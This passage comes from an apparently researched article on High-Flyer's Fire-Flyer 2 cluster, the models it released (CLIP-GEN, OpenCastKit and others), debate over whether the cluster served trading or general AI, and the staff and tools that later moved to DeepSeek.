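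The posts and manuals do not name any outside user, partner university or finished project. High-Flyer counted 1.35 million tasks in 2022 but did not separate guests' jobs from its own, so the total does not show whether outside researchers ran any of them. The best evidence would be a paper whose authors thank High-Flyer for computing time. None has come to light, although such acknowledgments are easy to miss because they usually appear at the end of a paper.

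There is clearer evidence that people outside the company knew about the scheduler. On OpenI, a Chinese platform where developers share code and computing resources, a user complained that training jobs could only use one GPU and had to wait a long time to start. The user asked OpenI to design a time-sharing system modeled on Fire-Flyer's. The user doesn't mention having used Fire-Flyer 2 and could have learned about the method from High-Flyer's public posts.

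The open-source release of HAI Platform has 299 stars on GitHub, which work like bookmarks, and 38 forks, which are copies other people made to work on the code. Among High-Flyer AI's repositories, only OpenCastKit has more stars, with 300. These numbers suggest that a few hundred developers were interested, but they don't show how many installed the scheduler on a cluster.

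## What the released models and later accounts show about High-Flyer's aims

High-Flyer AI worked on more than price prediction. Its GitHub repository, *hfai-models*, lists 12 models in eight fields, with a maintainer for each.

| Field | Models | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | mingchuan |
| Self-driving cars | HDMapNet and BEVFormer, which turn camera images into a view of the road from above | bixiao |
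| Time series | LTSF-formers, for long-range forecasts | wenjie |
| Images with text | CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, and CLIP-GEN, which draws pictures | chengqi |
| Images | ResNet50, a classifier | hfai |
| Images | MaskedAutoEncoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures | chengqi |
| Language | BERT, which fills in missing words | hfai |
| Language | GPT2, which writes text | chengqi |
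| Weather | OpenCastKit | wenjie |
| Graphs | DeepGCNs, for data about how things are connected | wenjie |

Only the time-series project looks close to trading. Other groups designed nearly all of the original models, and High-Flyer AI adapted them to train faster on Fire-Flyer 2. Of the 11 projects other than GPT2, ten read data from High-Flyer's own collection and seven use its faster layers, so the repository could also serve as worked examples for people learning hfai. GPT2 is the only language model in the repository that writes text, and the only project listed as using haiscale.

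### An image generator trained without captions

CLIP-GEN came from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP-GEN*, wanted to train an image generator without first collecting hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. They started from CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a sentence that describes it get similar embeddings, so one can stand in for the other. Training then works like this:

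1. A network called VQGAN learns to encode each picture as 256 tokens, chosen from a set of 16,384, and to rebuild the picture from them.
2. CLIP calculates the picture's embedding.
3. A third network, built like GPT-2, learns to predict the tokens one at a time from the embedding and the tokens before them.

If e is the embedding and s₁ to s₂₅₆ are the tokens, the third network learns the probability

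p(s | e) = ∏ᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, e)

A smaller term in the training objective penalizes the network if CLIP gives the rebuilt picture a different embedding from the original. After training, CLIP turns a user's sentence into an embedding, which the network uses in place of one from a picture. Training the generator requires no captions, but CLIP itself learned from 400 million captioned pictures, so the method still depends on captions that someone else collected.

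Wang and colleagues tested a CLIP-GEN model with 307 million parameters on COCO against CogView, which has 4 billion and was trained on 50 million captioned pictures. They used FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower scores are better. CLIP-GEN scored 20.7 and CogView 27.1. When the pictures were slightly blurred, CLIP-GEN's lead shrank, with 18.5 to CogView's 19.4. With more blurring, CogView scored better, with 13.9 to CLIP-GEN's 17.4. CLIP-GEN's advantage was therefore in fine detail. CLIP-GEN may also have had an unfair advantage, because the ByteDance team seems to have trained it on all of COCO's photographs, including those used for the test.

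CogView matched the captions better than CLIP-GEN, scoring 0.174 against 0.138. The paper calls this a 4% gap, but the difference is about 21% of CogView's score. CLIP-GEN also had trouble with numbers, for instance when the caption specified three plush bears.

High-Flyer AI's *CLIP-GEN* repository reimplements the method from ByteDance's March 2022 paper in PyTorch and includes a demonstration that uses models trained on COCO. The instructions list hfai as "to be released soon", so the code probably dates from 2022, not long after the paper. The repository includes sample pictures, but High-Flyer AI reports no scores of its own there.

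### Weather models and the work of 2023

High-Flyer AI's *OpenCastKit* reproduces the weather models FourCastNet, from a team that included Nvidia researchers, and GraphCast, from Google DeepMind. High-Flyer AI trained its versions on ERA5 data from January 1979 to December 2022. ERA5 is a record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

FourCastNet divides the globe into a grid of 720 by 1,440 points. The *OpenCastKit* model card shows that the model takes 20 weather variables at each point and predicts their values one step later, and that a second network estimates rainfall from those predictions. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast further ahead.

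High-Flyer AI gives a sample command for each training job. FourCastNet runs on 96 A100s with data parallelism, for 100 passes through the data and another 40 of fine-tuning. GraphCast runs on 256 A100s as a pipeline, for 200 passes. The instructions give no running time for either job. High-Flyer AI presents the forecasts as comparable with those of the European centre's physics-based system, but the model card includes no error scores. It illustrates the forecasts with maps of typhoon tracks and water vapor.

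The released weather models date from 2023. According to ecosyste.ms' *OpenCastKit* entry, the repository was created on 9 June 2022, so work on FourCastNet had probably begun by then. But the GraphCast paper only appeared in December 2022, and the training data runs to the end of that month. High-Flyer AI uploaded the trained parameters to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 30 March, according to the upload history of *OpenCastKit* (2023). High-Flyer announced its move into large models on 11 April, and the developers last updated the weather code on 18 April, so the two efforts briefly overlapped. OpenCastKit is still the only model on High-Flyer AI's Hugging Face page.

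### Was the cluster for trading or for general AI?

The simplest explanation for the cluster is that High-Flyer built it for trading. On this view, the blog helped the company recruit and build a reputation, and the other models and the offer to outsiders used spare capacity. Alternatively, High-Flyer may already have been working toward general AI.

There is a good case that High-Flyer's aim was trading. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster's international arm, reported that by 2021 High-Flyer was using machine learning throughout its operations. In its own history, High-Flyer says it built its first cluster to meet the needs of its trading models.

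The released models also seem far too small to explain a cluster of this size. If the GraphCast job had taken a whole month, it would have used about 184,000 GPU hours, or 0.3% of what High-Flyer reported for 2022. A dozen projects that size would come to less than 4%. Even allowing for many failed experiments, most of the computing probably went to work that High-Flyer didn't publish, and trading research is the obvious candidate.

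Whether High-Flyer was filling spare capacity is harder to judge. It reported that few machines were idle in 2022, but that may be partly because side projects and guests' jobs were using them.

The variety of models shows an interest in AI beyond finance. Weather forecasts can help commodity traders, but protein shapes are of little use to a stock trader. However, each model handles a separate task, and nothing in the repository combines them into a more general system.

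In the haiscale post of 6 December 2022, 小杞 recommended an interleaved pipeline schedule for models as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The post's tests used GPT-2 Medium, which is about 500 times smaller. Nvidia researchers and others had already published the schedule in 2021, and an engineer could work out that it suits models with many layers without training one. The advice therefore shows that High-Flyer AI was thinking about users with very large models, but not that it had trained such a model.

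High-Flyer appears to have had enough computing capacity in 2022 to train a model like GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, that training required 3.15 × 10²³ operations. At the 130 trillion operations per second that each GPU later reached with LLaMA-13B, the run would take about 670,000 GPU hours, or 1.2% of the 2022 total. The software of 2022 may have been slower, but even at half the speed the run would take only about 2.4%.

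There is no sign that such a run took place, though, and no record of High-Flyer AI releasing a large language model before 2023. When 于 asked Liang in May 2023 how DeepSeek would pay for its research, he said that its computing power and engineers already gave it half of what it needed. He didn't mention a large language model, which would have been natural to bring up if High-Flyer had already trained one.

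The choice of hardware is also evidence against an early plan for language models. GPT-3 had been out for a year when High-Flyer built Fire-Flyer 2 from PCIe cards. A firm set on building a rival to GPT-3 would have had good reason to pay for faster links between its GPUs. But High-Flyer did leave room for NVLink bridges, which suggests it had at least considered larger models. Overall, the evidence from 2021 and 2022 fits a trading firm with a broad interest in AI better than one with a plan for general AI.

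### What Liang and others said later

Liang explained the purchases in the same interview, a month after High-Flyer announced its change of direction. When Yu credited him with the foresight to stockpile 10,000 GPUs, he played this down, saying the number had grown gradually from one card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. He did so even though he was still hiring for DeepSeek and so had a reason to make the fund's earlier work sound ambitious.

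He attributed it mainly to curiosity about what AI could do. He said the real shock for people in the field had been AlexNet, an image classifier that revived interest in neural networks in 2012, and that by 2020 GPT-3 had made it clear that progress would take a lot of computing power. He compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play.

Liang also rejected the trading explanation, saying that a few GPUs would be enough for purely quantitative investing. This seems to conflict with the company's account of running short of computing power. Perhaps he meant that running a finished strategy takes few GPUs, while the research behind it takes many more. In the same answer he said that High-Flyer had done a lot of research outside investing, but his example was about finance. He wanted to know what kind of approach could describe the entire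 financial market, and whether it would also apply more widely. A project like that could have started as trading research and become more general.

His remark about GPT-3 doesn't fit the hardware very well either. If he already saw the need for scale in 2020, it is odd that he built a cluster mainly for small models. He may have seen the trend without yet planning to train large models himself.

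Yu interviewed Liang again in July 2024, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated English translation. By then DeepSeek was well known in the industry, and most of the conversation was about its models and prices. Liang didn't return to the reasons for buying the GPUs. He said that High-Flyer had strengthened his confidence in technology-driven innovation, and that outsiders saw only what it had done since 2015, although the team had been working for 16 years.

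When DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that Liang had started buying thousands of Nvidia GPUs in 2021 as a side project. One of his business partners remembered him at their first meeting as a nerdy man who talked about "building a 10,000-chip cluster to train his own models". The partner had thought that only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do this, and said that Liang couldn't explain what he wanted the cluster for beyond calling it a game changer. This is the best testimony that Liang had aims beyond ordinary trading, but "his own models" could refer to almost any kind of model, and the partner was looking back after DeepSeek's success.

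Two days later, Fortune (2025) gave a more commercial explanation for the change of direction. High-Flyer had lost money after regulators cracked down on quantitative trading, and under further pressure it moved into a field that China's government was promoting. That could help explain why the fund announced its plans in 2023, but not why it had bought so many GPUs two years earlier.

### Staff and tools at DeepSeek

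The author list of the 2024 Fire-Flyer paper links some of High-Flyer AI's staff to DeepSeek. It includes Xiao Bi, Chengqi Deng and Mingchuan Zhang, who seem to be three of the four people behind the maintainer names in hfai-models. The match for bixiao is the strongest because that name includes the surname, while chengqi and mingchuan are only given names. The fourth maintainer, wenjie, is almost certainly Wenjie Hu, whose name appears on an update to OpenCastKit. Hu isn't on the author list but may still have joined DeepSeek, since the paper only covers the cluster.

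The blogger 小杞 could be Chengqi Deng, though this is only a guess. Chinese nicknames often join 小 ("little") to the last syllable of a given name, and the haiscale post used the GPT2 project that chengqi maintained.

The tools are easier to trace from High-Flyer to DeepSeek. An and colleagues treat them as DeepSeek's own, though they refer readers to High-Flyer AI's GitHub page for the scheduler. 3FS was later released under DeepSeek's name.

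By 2026 DeepSeek was also publishing software for Huawei's Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) lists six tools that gained Ascend support on 30 September, including DeepGEMM, for matrix multiplication, and DeepEP, for communication between the parts of a mixture-of-experts model. Shan and Patel see this as an exchange, because DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to show what its chips can do.

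On 20 October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, its software for *inference* (running a trained model to answer users), which works on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer* (2026) ("DeepSeek open-sources its inference framework DeepInfer") reports that the company's stated aim was to help others cut their computing costs and energy use. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend.

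That code already serves large numbers of real users, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* ("DeepSeek gets to the heart of the matter and delivers the lifeline that Chinese chips need most", 2026). With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens per second.

The same article quotes Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of a rival AI company, 01.AI, as saying that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited DeepSeek to ask its young engineers for technical advice, and that they suggested changes to the design of Nvidia's chips. Lee attributed their skill to the team's background in quantitative trading, where they had learned to get more performance out of hardware. He wasn't part of High-Flyer, but tools such as hfreduce, which made up for the limits of cheap cards, partly support his explanation.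 High-Flyer accepted those limits to save money, whereas DeepSeek has turned to Ascend while it can't get enough chips.

DeepSeek's way of publishing has changed more than its engineering. Many of High-Flyer's posts taught people to use the company's own cluster, while DeepInfer lets other companies run models on their own machines. DeepInfer probably contains little code from hfai, which was built for training.
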